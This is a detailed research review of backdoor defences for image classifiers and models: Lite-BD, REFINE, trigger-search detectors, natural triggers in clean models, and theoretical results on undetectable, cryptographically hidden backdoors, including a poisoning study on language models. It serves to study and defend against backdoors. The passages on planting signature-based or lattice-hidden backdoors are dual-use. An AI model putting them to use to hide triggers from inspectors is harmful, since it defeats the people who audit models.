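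If the model gives the restored image a different label, the program treats the original label as the result of a trigger and returns the new one. If the label stays the same, either the image was clean or the trigger survived, and the program starts the second stage. It computes the Fourier transform of the restored image and divides the spectrum into n rings of equal width, from low to high frequency. For each ring, it removes only that ring, converts the result back into pixels and queries the model.

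If removing a ring changes the label, the program treats this as evidence that the trigger was in that ring. If several rings have this effect, it selects the one with the highest frequency, because removing that ring usually damages the image least. It then smooths or sharpens the image with that ring removed and uses the result for the prediction. If no removal changes the label, the program treats the image as clean and returns the original.

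With the better of two super-resolution networks, Lite-BD reduced the average attack success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 7.2%, and the model labelled 82.1% of triggered images correctly. ZIP and SampDetox, which restore images with diffusion models, left average attack success rates of 40.4% and 29.4%.

Some of this advantage may depend on the size of the patch. ZIP failed completely against Miah and Bi's 6-by-6 patch, and they suggest that the diffusion model may have rebuilt the patch. In *REFINE*'s comparison, ZIP reduced the ASR of a 3-by-3 patch to 19%.

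Miah and Bi also tested each stage separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack. The table's first three numeric columns give the ASR, and the last gives the share of triggered images that were classified correctly.

| Trigger | Shrinking only | Band filtering only | Both stages | Correct label, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| Blend | 3.8% | 84.2% | 1.4% | 84.5% |
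| WaNet warp | 6.6% | 98.2% | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| BppAttack rounding | 2.4% | 98.7% | 1.2% | 90.7% |
| Sine-wave stripes (SIG) | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% | 48.4% |
| Smooth trigger (LF) | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 74.8% |

Shrinking accounts for nearly all of the defence's effect on the first four triggers, and only the last two need band filtering. Miah and Bi attribute this partly to high-frequency components in the stripes. But shrinking removes high frequencies first, so stripes that survive it probably have lower frequencies.

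The stripes were also harder to remove with both stages than with band filtering alone. Enlarging the image may have altered them so they no longer fitted neatly into one ring, although Miah and Bi don't test this.

The figures for these two triggers are not very stable. In the main experiment, the ASR after both stages was 35.6% for the stripes and 1.6% for the smooth trigger. These figures differ from those in the table by too much for the choice of 1,000 images to be the only cause.

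### Clean accuracy, queries and triggers in several bands

Lite-BD lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.3% to 88.2%. This average understates the usual loss, because accuracy rose for the two attacks that leave the training labels unchanged and fell by about 6.5 points for the other eight. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, average clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 73.4%. With the other super-resolution network, it fell only to 79.3%, but the remaining ASR was 17.5% instead of 11.3%.

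The rule for choosing a label contributes to these losses because Lite-BD, like FIRE, accepts a changed label even when the model's first answer was correct. If removing each of ten rings independently changed the label of 1% of clean images, the ten together would change the labels of nearly 10%. Narrower rings would remove less of the image each time, but Lite-BD would need more of them.

Miah and Bi don't specify how many rings they used. With n rings, Lite-BD needs at most n + 2 queries: one for the original image, one for the restored image and one for each ring. Many triggered images need only two because shrinking already changes their label, but a clean image normally needs all n + 2.

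The average running time on CIFAR-10 was about 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox. It was 0.02 seconds for patches and 0.12 for the smooth trigger, which usually requires the second stage. Clean inputs also go through both stages, and most inputs to a working system are clean, so 0.12 seconds is probably a better estimate of the typical running time.

Removing one ring at a time can fail if a trigger occupies several. Suppose the trigger has parts in two rings and either part is enough to activate the backdoor. When the program removes one ring, the part in the other still produces the target label, so the program labels the image clean and returns it with the trigger intact. If the backdoor needs both parts, removing either one stops it from activating.

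Covering every combination of 16 rings would take 65,535 queries per image, the same number as in the model search described earlier. Removing all frequencies above a gradually falling cut-off would take only 16 queries, but a low-frequency trigger would survive until little of the image was left.

Miah and Bi don't test Lite-BD against triggers spread over several rings. Their ten attacks exclude FTrojan and the attack on sensitive frequencies, which both use more than one frequency. Shrinking might remove enough of these triggers to disable them, but this needs a direct test.

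A trigger confined to a single ring is difficult to remove without damaging the image if that ring also contains content needed for classification. A defence can then lower the ASR, the usual measure of an attack's success, without restoring the correct labels. When Miah and Bi used only band filtering against the stripes, the ASR fell to 3.2%, but only 63.2% of the images received their correct label. About a third received a wrong label other than the attacker's target. On a MobileNetV1, the full method lowered the ASR of the stripes to 0.4%, but the model classified only 26.2% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 72.9% of clean images before the defence.

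The traffic-sign results are harder to interpret. For LIRA, the attack that adds learned noise, Miah and Bi report that 80.4% of triggered images received their correct label and 51.5% received the target label. Both can be right only if the target was the correct label for at least 31.9% of the images. The traffic-sign results for several other attacks have the same problem, so the CIFAR-10 figures are a better guide.

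### How REFINE changes the meaning of the labels

A filtered picture of a cat normally still has to look like a cat to the model. REFINE drops this requirement by changing what the model's labels mean. For an input x, it computes

y = M(F(T(x)))

where F is the original model, T is a network that alters the image, and M is a fixed list that exchanges the labels. The weights of F don't change.

Suppose the model has three classes, and M changes "dog" to "cat", "frog" to "dog" and "cat" to "frog". For a photograph of a cat to get the right final label, T has to change it into an image the model labels "dog". T can therefore change the picture heavily, and has to, because M maps no label to itself.

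The defender draws M at random, then trains T, a UNet, on unlabelled clean images, using the model's original predictions as the correct labels. One part of the training loss encourages the final answer to match the original prediction. Another makes altered images of the same class similar to one another and different from those of other classes. Without this second part, clean accuracy was usually one or two points lower.

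*REFINE* supports the design with a theorem. For a model with K classes, the average change in the output probabilities when a defence turns x into x̃ satisfies

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W(μ, μ̃)

Here μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the model's features before and after the change, and W is the Wasserstein distance between them, roughly how far one distribution has to move on average to become the other. The factor α is the largest ratio between the probability density of an altered image given its original and the overall density of that altered image. The paper concludes that a defence that barely changes the features can't change the prediction for a triggered image much.

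The theorem does not show that REFINE works, so the case for the defence has to rest on its experiments. REFINE uses a fixed transformation, which gives exactly one altered image for each original. This makes α infinite for continuous images, so the bound rules nothing out. Even with a finite α, the theorem would only permit a large change in the prediction, not guarantee one.

On CIFAR-10, REFINE lowered the average ASR of seven attacks to 1.1%, while average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.5%. It reduced the ASR of the rotation trigger to 1.2%, whereas ShrinkPad and BDMAE left it at 100%. On 50 ImageNet classes, the highest ASR with REFINE was 2.7%. Clean accuracy rose slightly for three of the attacks and fell for the other four, by as much as 4.5 points. The experiments included patches, a blend, a warp and a rotation, but no trigger that overwrites frequency coefficients.

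Exchanging the labels also makes the ASR harder to interpret. Suppose the attacker's target is "frog" and the trigger survives T. The model outputs "frog", and M changes this to "dog". The image doesn't count towards the ASR because the final label isn't the target, but that label still depends on the trigger and is wrong unless the image shows a dog. *REFINE*'s main results give clean accuracy and ASR but not accuracy on triggered images, so they don't show whether T has destroyed the trigger or the trigger still works and leads to another label.

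The same problem affects the test of the label exchange. The ASR was between 63% and 99.5% for six of the seven attacks without the exchange, and below 2% for all seven with it. The paper attributes the drop to T being able to distort images more when the labels change. This is plausible, but renaming the target label would have lowered the ASR even if T had distorted the images no more than before. The paper argues from a separate test that choosing M at random also helps against attackers who know the method, and it probably does.

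REFINE also needs much more data than most downloaders have. The main experiments assume unlabelled images from the same distribution as the training data. In a test with a patch backdoor, using all of CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 91.2%. With 20% of the data, or about 10,000 images, clean accuracy fell to 83.9%, though the ASR stayed at 2.2%. The images can also come from a different dataset. With CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points and the ASR was 1.4%.

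Training T normally requires the model's weights. An operator who receives only the probability of each class can first train a substitute model to imitate the original, then train T on the substitute. In this setting, the ASR stayed below 4% and clean accuracy fell by about two to four points.

### Comparing the costs

The three main methods lose clean images in different ways. The table's CIFAR-10 figures come from different experiments and computers, so small differences between them mean little.

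| | Cosine-transform detector | Lite-BD | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on clean images | About 2.3% rejected | 5.1 points of accuracy | 1.4 points of accuracy |
| Model queries per image | None for inspection | Up to n + 2 | One |
| Time per image | Not reported | 0.02 to 0.13 seconds | About 0.0006 seconds, after 37 minutes of training |
| Frequency bands examined | All at once | n rings, one at a time | None separately |
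| Triggers without strong high-frequency traces | Smooth trigger | Smooth trigger, sine-wave stripes | Warp and rotation, but no frequency-coefficient trigger |

REFINE needs the least computation per image and has the smallest measured loss of accuracy, so it suits an operator who has the model's weights and thousands of suitable images. Lite-BD is more practical for somebody who sees only the predicted labels and has no data for training. The detector is useful when the system can reject an image or pass it to a person, but it can't supply the correct label for an image it rejects.

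Testing each frequency band separately also doesn't guarantee a defence against triggers in every band. Lite-BD examines every ring, but if a trigger shares a ring with essential picture content, the trigger may survive, or removing it may also remove content the model needs to predict the correct label. REFINE's transformation may disrupt triggers in any band without examining bands at all. To find out, researchers would have to test it on low-, middle- and high-frequency triggers and on triggers that combine these bands, and report accuracy on triggered images as well as ASR.

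## The case that no defence can cover every trigger

Testing can't show that a defence works against every trigger, because an attacker can always choose one that nobody has tested. Some researchers have therefore looked for proofs of what a defence can and cannot do. Their results cover four settings, and a proof in one rarely applies to another.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender must do |
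|---|---|---|---|
| No-free-lunch theorem | Part of the training data | The trained model and clean samples | Decide whether the attacker poisoned the data |
| Undetectable backdoors | The training process | The model's answers, or the whole model | Tell the model from an honestly trained one |
| Defendability | The whole model, but not which input is the trigger | The whole model and one input | Decide whether the input is the trigger |
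| Removal without detection | The whole model and the input | The model's answers and sometimes labelled samples | Give an answer that the backdoor doesn't affect |

### A detector that knows nothing about the attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether a detector could recognise any backdoor without knowing how the attacker works. In their setup, clean training samples come from a distribution P. An attacker may replace a fraction γ of them with samples from another distribution Q, changing images, labels or both. A model is then trained in the standard way on the resulting N samples, and the detector must decide whether the attacker interfered.

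The error α is the probability of a wrong decision when clean and poisoned data are equally likely, so guessing gives 0.5. An error of 0.1 means neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate can exceed 20%. A universal detector must have an error of at most α for every permitted pair of P and Q.

If P and Q were identical, there would be nothing to detect. Pichler and colleagues therefore require a total variation distance of at least 1 − β between them. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. With β = 0.1, some set of samples is at least 90 percentage points more likely under one distribution than under the other. The condition makes detection easier because it excludes attacks that barely change the data.

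They then define four types of detector, each with more information than the last.

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean samples |
| 1 | The training data and some clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution P |
| 3 | The training data, P and the attacker's distribution Q |

Someone who downloads a finished model has a Type 0 problem. Each later type of detector can do anything the previous type can, because a Type 1 detector can train the model itself, a Type 2 detector can draw its own clean samples from P, and a Type 3 detector can ignore Q. So if a Type 2 detector cannot reach a given error, the downloader cannot reach it either, however many clean samples they collect.

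### How much data the detector would need

The theorem gives a minimum number of training samples for a Type 2 detector with error α:

N ≥ log(2α)/2 + √((log 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α)))

Here |X| is the number of possible samples, and the logarithms are natural. If |X| is infinite, no finite amount of data lets the detector beat guessing in the worst case.

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the bound is −0.80 + √(0.65 + 6,552.6 × 1.609), or about 101.9, so the detector needs at least 102 samples. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the MNIST handwritten digits, the minimum is about 4 × 10¹¹⁷ samples. For colour photographs the size of those in CIFAR-10, it is more than 10³⁶⁹⁷, even with β = 0.001, which makes the detector's task easier.

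The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose every possible sample is equally likely under P. The attacker draws a random list of β|X| samples and takes all the poisoned samples from it. The list covers at most a fraction β of the possible samples, so Q is far enough from P to satisfy the condition. But the detector doesn't have access to the list. As long as the attacker doesn't use any entry twice, the poisoned samples are random draws from P, and the data has the same distribution as clean data.

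A defender can detect this attacker only through repeated samples. For the 4-by-4 images, the list has 6,553 entries. If the attacker replaces all the training data, 102 draws from the list have about a 55% chance of including a repeat, compared with about 8% for 102 clean samples. For larger images, the list is so long that repeats practically never occur.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that every detector has some attack that defeats it, but a detector designed for that attack may still do very well. In the proof's example, a Type 3 detector has the list, and if the attacker replaces all the data, the detector needs only one sample to reduce its error to 5%.

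Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has to separate two clouds of points and a detector that examines the data along a single direction. An attacker who knows that direction moves points and flips their labels without changing the distribution along it. The attacker poisoned about half of the 150 samples and altered the classifier's decisions, but the detector raised no alarm. A detector that examined another direction might have detected the attack.

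The proof's worst case is also unlike image classification. It makes every combination of image and label equally likely, so nearly all the images are noise and a classifier has nothing to learn. The definition also doesn't require the attack to achieve anything, since Q only has to differ from P. A useful trigger has to send many images to the target label, which considerably restricts the choice of Q. The theorem rules out a detector for arbitrary poisoned data, but it doesn't prove that a backdoor with a high attack success rate in a photograph classifier can escape every detector.

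Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in specific cases, but argue that a successful detector must know something about the attacker, explicitly or implicitly. A warp template with a fixed range of grid sizes relies on explicit knowledge. UNICORN's learned transform needs no named trigger type, but its limits on mask size and visible change are assumptions about the attacker. Some assumptions are safer than others, since an attacker usually loses more by making a trigger unreliable than by making it larger.

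They also prove that detection is possible when |X| is small enough. The detector counts how often each possible sample occurs and compares the frequencies with P. It reaches error α if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²)

For the 4-by-4 images with all the data poisoned, about 37 billion samples are enough for detection. The two theorems don't show whether detection is possible with between 102 and about 37 billion samples.

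Another result connects the problem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising data from an unfamiliar source. Suppose this task is learnable for the permitted pairs of P and Q, meaning that a method exists whose error approaches the best possible as it sees more clean samples. A Type 1 detector can then come as close as desired to the error of a Type 3 detector that knows the attack. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the exact trigger if the family of possible attacks is narrow enough for the task to be learnable. However, both positive results assume access to the training data, so they don't apply to a defender who has only the model.

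### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The no-free-lunch theorem applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) relies instead on limits to the detector's computing power. The attacker in that paper is a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank and secretly sells approvals.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a circuit to the network that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the network's normal answer. A customer can include a valid signature by changing a few minor details of an application.

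Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even with access to the weights. Trigger inversion therefore fails, whatever transforms it covers. Captured triggered inputs don't help anyone make new ones either. But the construction doesn't hide the signature checker, so an inspector who reads the weights might recognise it.

The second construction can withstand such an inspection. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosines, which classifies an input x by the sign of

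Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Normally the weights gᵢ are random. The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on honest data but draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and so does the classification. Under standard assumptions about the difficulty of lattice problems, no efficient program can distinguish the tampered weights from honest ones.

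This trigger is a fixed pattern added to the input, one of the simplest a template could describe. A defender could have exactly the right template and still have no efficient way to find the trigger. The paper proves this strong form of undetectability only for networks with one hidden layer and random features, including a version with ReLU units in place of cosines. It is not yet known whether such backdoors can survive further training.

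An attacker who can only poison labels has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that such an attacker must teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. The attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn. If the model can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples as the model needed can learn it too by running the same training.

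Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models identified triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all the positions, neither did better than chance on new sequences. The attacker's models still classified their own training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy, so an attacker who needs a backdoor for only a fixed list of inputs might not need a learnable rule.

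The argument assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which many defenders lack. In another experiment, the trigger required several strings to appear together, and Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose the examples. This worked for up to eight strings, but some runs failed with nine and most failed with ten.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an operator who has the whole model and must judge whether one input is a trigger. In their game, the attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class. The trigger is a random draw from that distribution. The attacker then replaces f with another function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.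 The defender sees either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be drawn at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases indistinguishable. The results also have limited application to image triggers, because the trigger in this game is a single input rather than a warp or filter that the attacker can apply to any photograph.

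With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is proportional to dε until it reaches one half. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from small samples labelled by the suspect model. Most of these samples contain none of the few inputs whose labels the attacker changed, so a majority vote of the new functions usually gives the clean answer. The defender rejects an input if the suspect model's output differs from the vote.

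In the proof, the chance of failure is at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the share of inputs the backdoor affects. For d = 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this is 0.15%. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the bound is 150%, which guarantees nothing. Large neural networks have a much higher VC dimension, so for them the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

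A defender with limited computing power can still protect any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized logical circuits. An attacker can scramble such a circuit so that nobody can feasibly find the altered answer in it. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so an efficient defence for networks with arbitrary weights is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but an attacker could produce it by writing the weights directly.

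A defender can sometimes do better by examining how a model reaches its answer, as with decision trees. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a particular leaf 20 checks deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a deep leaf, and ordinary inputs rarely reach one in a tree of moderate size. The defender can therefore flag inputs that lead to unusually deep leaves, without learning a new function or knowing what the trigger looks like.

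### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 58, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20 and 58 − 20. The user then asks it to add the results, 57 and 38, which gives 95. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 58 wrong.

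Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this idea to cases where the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The defender queries the model at random but related points, where a backdoor affecting few inputs rarely interferes, and combines the answers. Another construction produces a complete clean model for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Both methods need only the model's answers, so they work even if cryptography hides the backdoor. The resulting labels are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. They have good accuracy on average but are not guaranteed to be correct for every input.

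This approach replaces assumptions about the attacker with assumptions about the task. Nobody has shown that the labels of ordinary photographs are close to a simple polynomial of their pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence for practical methods.

The earlier paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works only if the trigger's change to the input stays within a limit. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that exceeds the limit, and a strong colour filter may already do so.

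### What a guaranteed false-positive rate means

Pichler and colleagues also complain that most researchers test defences only on backdoored models and don't report false alarms. For detectors that judge individual inputs, conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on false alarms without any knowledge of the attacker. The operator first records a suspicion score for each of n clean inputs. For a new input, the operator computes

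p = (1 + number of clean inputs with at least the same score)/(n + 1)

and rejects the input if p is at most ε. With 99 clean inputs and ε = 0.05, this means rejecting an input only if its score is among the five highest of the 100. A new clean input is equally likely to have any rank, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. As *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) notes, this requires the new clean input to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information. If a road camera calibrated on daytime pictures starts working at night, the guarantee no longer holds.

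*RPP* (2026) applies the same idea to poisoned training samples and gives a limit of α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen false-alarm level and n is the number of clean samples. With 99 clean samples and α = 0.05, the limit is 6%.

Calibrating a detector to limit false alarms does not guarantee detection, because the calibration uses no information about triggered inputs. A detector that assigned random scores would also keep false alarms to 5%, but it would catch only 5% of triggered inputs. *IDEA* (2026), which presents a detector for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, calibrated every competing detector in this way, so they all had the same limit on false alarms, however well they recognised triggers.

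A guarantee of detection also needs a condition on the attack, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that any such guarantee can cover only a restricted set of attacks. *CBD* (2023) claims a guarantee for whole models and describes earlier detectors as purely empirical. Pichler and colleagues note that existing guarantees based on adding noise hold only for very small, faint triggers, so they offer little protection against a filter that changes the colours of the whole picture.

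## Whether finding a trigger shows that a transform space was covered

Defences that search for triggers usually count a search as successful if the recovered trigger works. Popovic and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that any trigger with a high attack success rate (ASR) is a vulnerability, whether planted or accidental. Finding such a trigger is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it is weaker evidence that the search covers the attacker's transform. The trigger may be a by-product of an attack that used a different transform, or a weakness that the model would have had without any attack.

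A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the model may be clean, the trigger may lie outside the search space, or the optimiser may have stopped too early. Popovic and colleagues shortened the search when tuning DeBackdoor's other settings, because the full search separated the test models perfectly and left no room for improvement. The shorter search made mistakes even though it used the same templates. They found 1,000 steps sufficient for warps and learned noise but used 10,000 for patches and blends, so a search that is long enough for one trigger type may be too short for another.

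A defender can check whether a search is likely to miss a trigger by planting a known backdoor in a similar model and running the same search on it. If the search misses the planted trigger, then finding no trigger in the suspect model is little evidence that the model is clean.

### What the measures show

Researchers use several measures of success, and a search can do well on one and badly on another.

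| Measure | Definition | Limitation as evidence of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ASR-Inv | Share of unused images that the recovered trigger sends to the target label | A clean model may have an equally effective trigger |
| Similarity to the true trigger | Overlap of the two masks, or cosine similarity of the two patterns | Requires the true trigger, and a warp has no mask |
| Target-label accuracy | Share of backdoored models for which the search names the attacker's label | A by-product trigger can lead to the same label |
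| AUROC (area under the ROC curve) | Probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one | Gives no threshold for judging a single model |
| True- and false-positive rates | Shares of backdoored and of clean models that the search flags | Apply only to the trigger types and clean models in the test |

ASR-Inv shows whether a recovered trigger works on new images. UNICORN's average of 95.60% is good by this measure, but testing only backdoored models can't show how often the same search would succeed on clean ones.

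The usual measure of mask overlap is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. If the true trigger is a 3-by-3 patch and the search returns the same patch one pixel to the right, the masks share 6 of 12 pixels and the overlap is 0.5. A close match is strong evidence that the search can find that kind of trigger, but a poor match is harder to interpret because the search may have exposed the backdoor through another trigger.

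An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and at 0.9 a clean model outscores a backdoored one in about 10% of pairs. The owner of a single model also needs a threshold, which even a perfect AUROC doesn't provide. DeBackdoor ranked every LIRA model above every clean one, but many LIRA models scored below its standard threshold.

Coverage is best measured by the true-positive rate for each trigger type at a fixed false-positive rate, because a mean over attacks can hide a type that the defence misses. In a comparison by Popovic and colleagues, who took most of the rival methods' results from an earlier paper, Neural Cleanse caught 100% of patch backdoors, 100% of blend backdoors and 51% of filter backdoors in traffic-sign models, for a mean of 84%. Adding two more patch attacks that it always caught would raise the mean to 90%, but it would still catch only 51% of filter backdoors.

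Estimating a separate detection rate for each type of trigger requires testing enough models of that type. A search that catches 20 out of 20 models with warping triggers may still have a true detection rate as low as 83%.

### Triggers that an attack leaves behind

DeBackdoor detects LIRA by searching for one fixed noise pattern, although the attack adds different noise to every image. The patterns it found in LIRA models had an average continuous attack success rate (cASR) of 98.6% on handwritten digits and 93.4% on traffic signs, compared with 16.0% and 10.2% in clean models. Popovic and colleagues conclude that a model trained on input-specific triggers also learns fixed ones as a by-product. Their results from two older detectors, AEVA and B3D, support this explanation. Neither was built for learned noise, but both did better on LIRA than on WaNet, whose warp left fewer fixed triggers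 for them to find.

Finding a by-product trigger helps a defender who only wants to know whether to reject a model. It is limited evidence of coverage, because the search never explored the space of input-specific noise. The search succeeded because LIRA's training happened to create a simpler, fixed trigger. An attack that used similar noise but left no fixed trigger could escape the same search.

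A theoretical analysis by Reese and colleagues helps explain why some attacks are easier to detect. It measures how far a backdoored model's behaviour departs from a clean model's. The difference grows if the trigger still works after small alterations, and if the attack also changes the model's answers on inputs without the trigger. A search may therefore succeed partly because the attack was imprecise. An experiment by Popovic and colleagues fits this explanation. Against c-BaN, an attack that uses a generator to produce many different patches, the older detectors tended to do better as the number of triggers in each model rose, since they needed to find only one.

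Researchers could separate by-products from real coverage by running every template on every attack. If a patch search flags models with frequency backdoors as often as a frequency search does, little of the frequency search's success can be credited to its template. A search can succeed on attacks that don't match its template, as when the filter setting of ABS did well on patches.

### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

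DeBackdoor detected patch triggers least well on the simplest images, handwritten digits. On models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, its AUROC for patches was 0.9 on digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. Popovic and colleagues attribute this to the size of the patches, which could be as large as 10 by 10 pixels. A patch of that size covers about 13% of a 28-by-28 image and can change part of the digit. In clean models, the search found triggers clustered in the centre of the image, where the digit is, and their success rate approached 100% when the size limit was loose enough.

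The search also identified the wrong target label in 5.6% of the patch-backdoored digit models, and that label was always 8. Adding a few strokes easily turns other digits into an 8. The clean models for CIFAR-100 and traffic signs were each biased toward one label too. A stricter size limit would exclude many of these natural triggers, but also the largest patches that attackers had used. More search steps wouldn't solve this, because the natural and planted triggers overlap in the search space.

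Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for such triggers systematically. They collected 56 models that others had trained in the normal way, comprising 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse computer programs. For images they used two templates. The first describes local changes:

x' = (1 − m(x))x + m(x)t(x)

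This is the patch formula of Neural Cleanse, except that the mask m and pattern t may now depend on the image. The second template describes changes to the whole picture:

x' = D(C(E(x)))

Here E is an existing encoder that turns the image into features, D is the matching decoder, and C is a single convolutional layer that the search trains. For both templates, the search minimises

ℓ(y, f(x')) + λk(d/β)ᵇ

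The first term is low when the model f assigns the altered image to the target label y. In the second term, d is the distance between the original and altered images in a chosen space, and β is the largest distance the researchers want to allow. The exponent b is greater than 1, so the penalty rises steeply as d approaches and passes that limit. The constants λ and k set the weight of the penalty.

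Tao and colleagues grouped existing image attacks into four classes by the space and the kind of distance that limit them. Patches, for instance, change a limited number of pixels, while filters make a limited change to an image's features. By adjusting d and the templates to each class, they found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. On the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and a third scanner found 65, all of which were patches. One natural trigger covered 0.9% of an ImageNet photograph and switched the model's prediction to the target label on 93.8% of 50,000 validation images.

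The table gives results for 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the best of the five or six target labels tried. No natural trigger was larger than the planted trigger of the same type. The last column counts the models whose trigger would pass the 90% threshold that UNICORN uses to flag a backdoor.

| Trigger type | Average ASR in clean models | Models above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise that encodes a message | 95.5% | 19 of 20 |
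| Patch | 88.3% | 11 of 20 |
| Blend | 86.4% | 13 of 20 |
| Sine-wave stripes | 68.7% | 0 of 20 |
| Instagram filter | 68.0% | 1 of 20 |
| WaNet warp | 31.5% | 0 of 20 |

UNICORN's additional constraints might reject many of these triggers, but a search that relied on ASR alone would flag more than half of the clean models for patches and none for warps. DeBackdoor's warp search also gave low scores on clean CIFAR-10 models. A working warp is therefore much stronger evidence of an attack than a working patch, so a single threshold for every template is hard to justify.

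The same study found natural triggers in the frequency domain. Tao and colleagues replaced the pixels in the first template with Fourier coefficients. The result fits UNICORN's general definition of a trigger, with the Fourier transform as φ. Under a tight limit on the change to the spectrum, they found triggers in 20 normally trained models, with an average ASR of 89.4%. These triggers mainly altered high frequencies and looked like raindrops or ripples on the picture. A defender who finds a working frequency trigger therefore can't assume that an attacker put it there.

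Natural triggers seem to come mostly from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three models and tried them on other models trained on the same dataset, where most had an attack success rate above 70%. A defender who has a clean model trained on similar data can test a recovered trigger on it. If the trigger works on both models, it is probably natural.

Removing natural triggers of one kind does not remove other kinds. Retraining a CIFAR-10 model against patches lowered the ASR of natural patches from 95.0% to 26.9%, but the ASR of a sunrise-style effect fell only from 89.9% to 73.3%. Retraining against style changes lowered the sunrise effect's ASR to 35.8% and left the patches' ASR at 82.1%. This suggests that searching one transform space reveals little about a model's weaknesses in another.

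Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. Finding a natural trigger is useful to a buyer who wants a dependable model, but it is a false alarm for a buyer who only wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the model.

### How false alarms grow with the search

DeBackdoor and UNICORN both report results on clean models, so the complaint by Pichler and colleagues that defences seldom report false alarms is too broad for the searches described here. But false alarms matter a lot, because a model a user checks is likely to be clean. Suppose one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of backdoors and flags 4% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 95 backdoored and 396 clean ones, so about one alarm in five would be correct.

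Widening the search makes this worse. If each search has an independent probability q of raising a false alarm on a clean model, the probability of at least one false alarm in k searches is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each search has a false-alarm probability q of 0.1%, searching four templates for each of ten labels (40 searches) gives a false-alarm rate of 3.9% per clean model. With 1,000 labels, the rate over 4,000 searches is 98%. To bring it back to 3.9%, the defender would have to tighten the threshold until q was about 0.001%.

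Searches of the same model are not independent. A label that is easy to imitate, such as the digit 8, may cause false alarms with several templates at once, and the overall false-alarm rate then rises more slowly as templates are added. The chance of a false alarm also differs between templates, as the results for patches and warps show.

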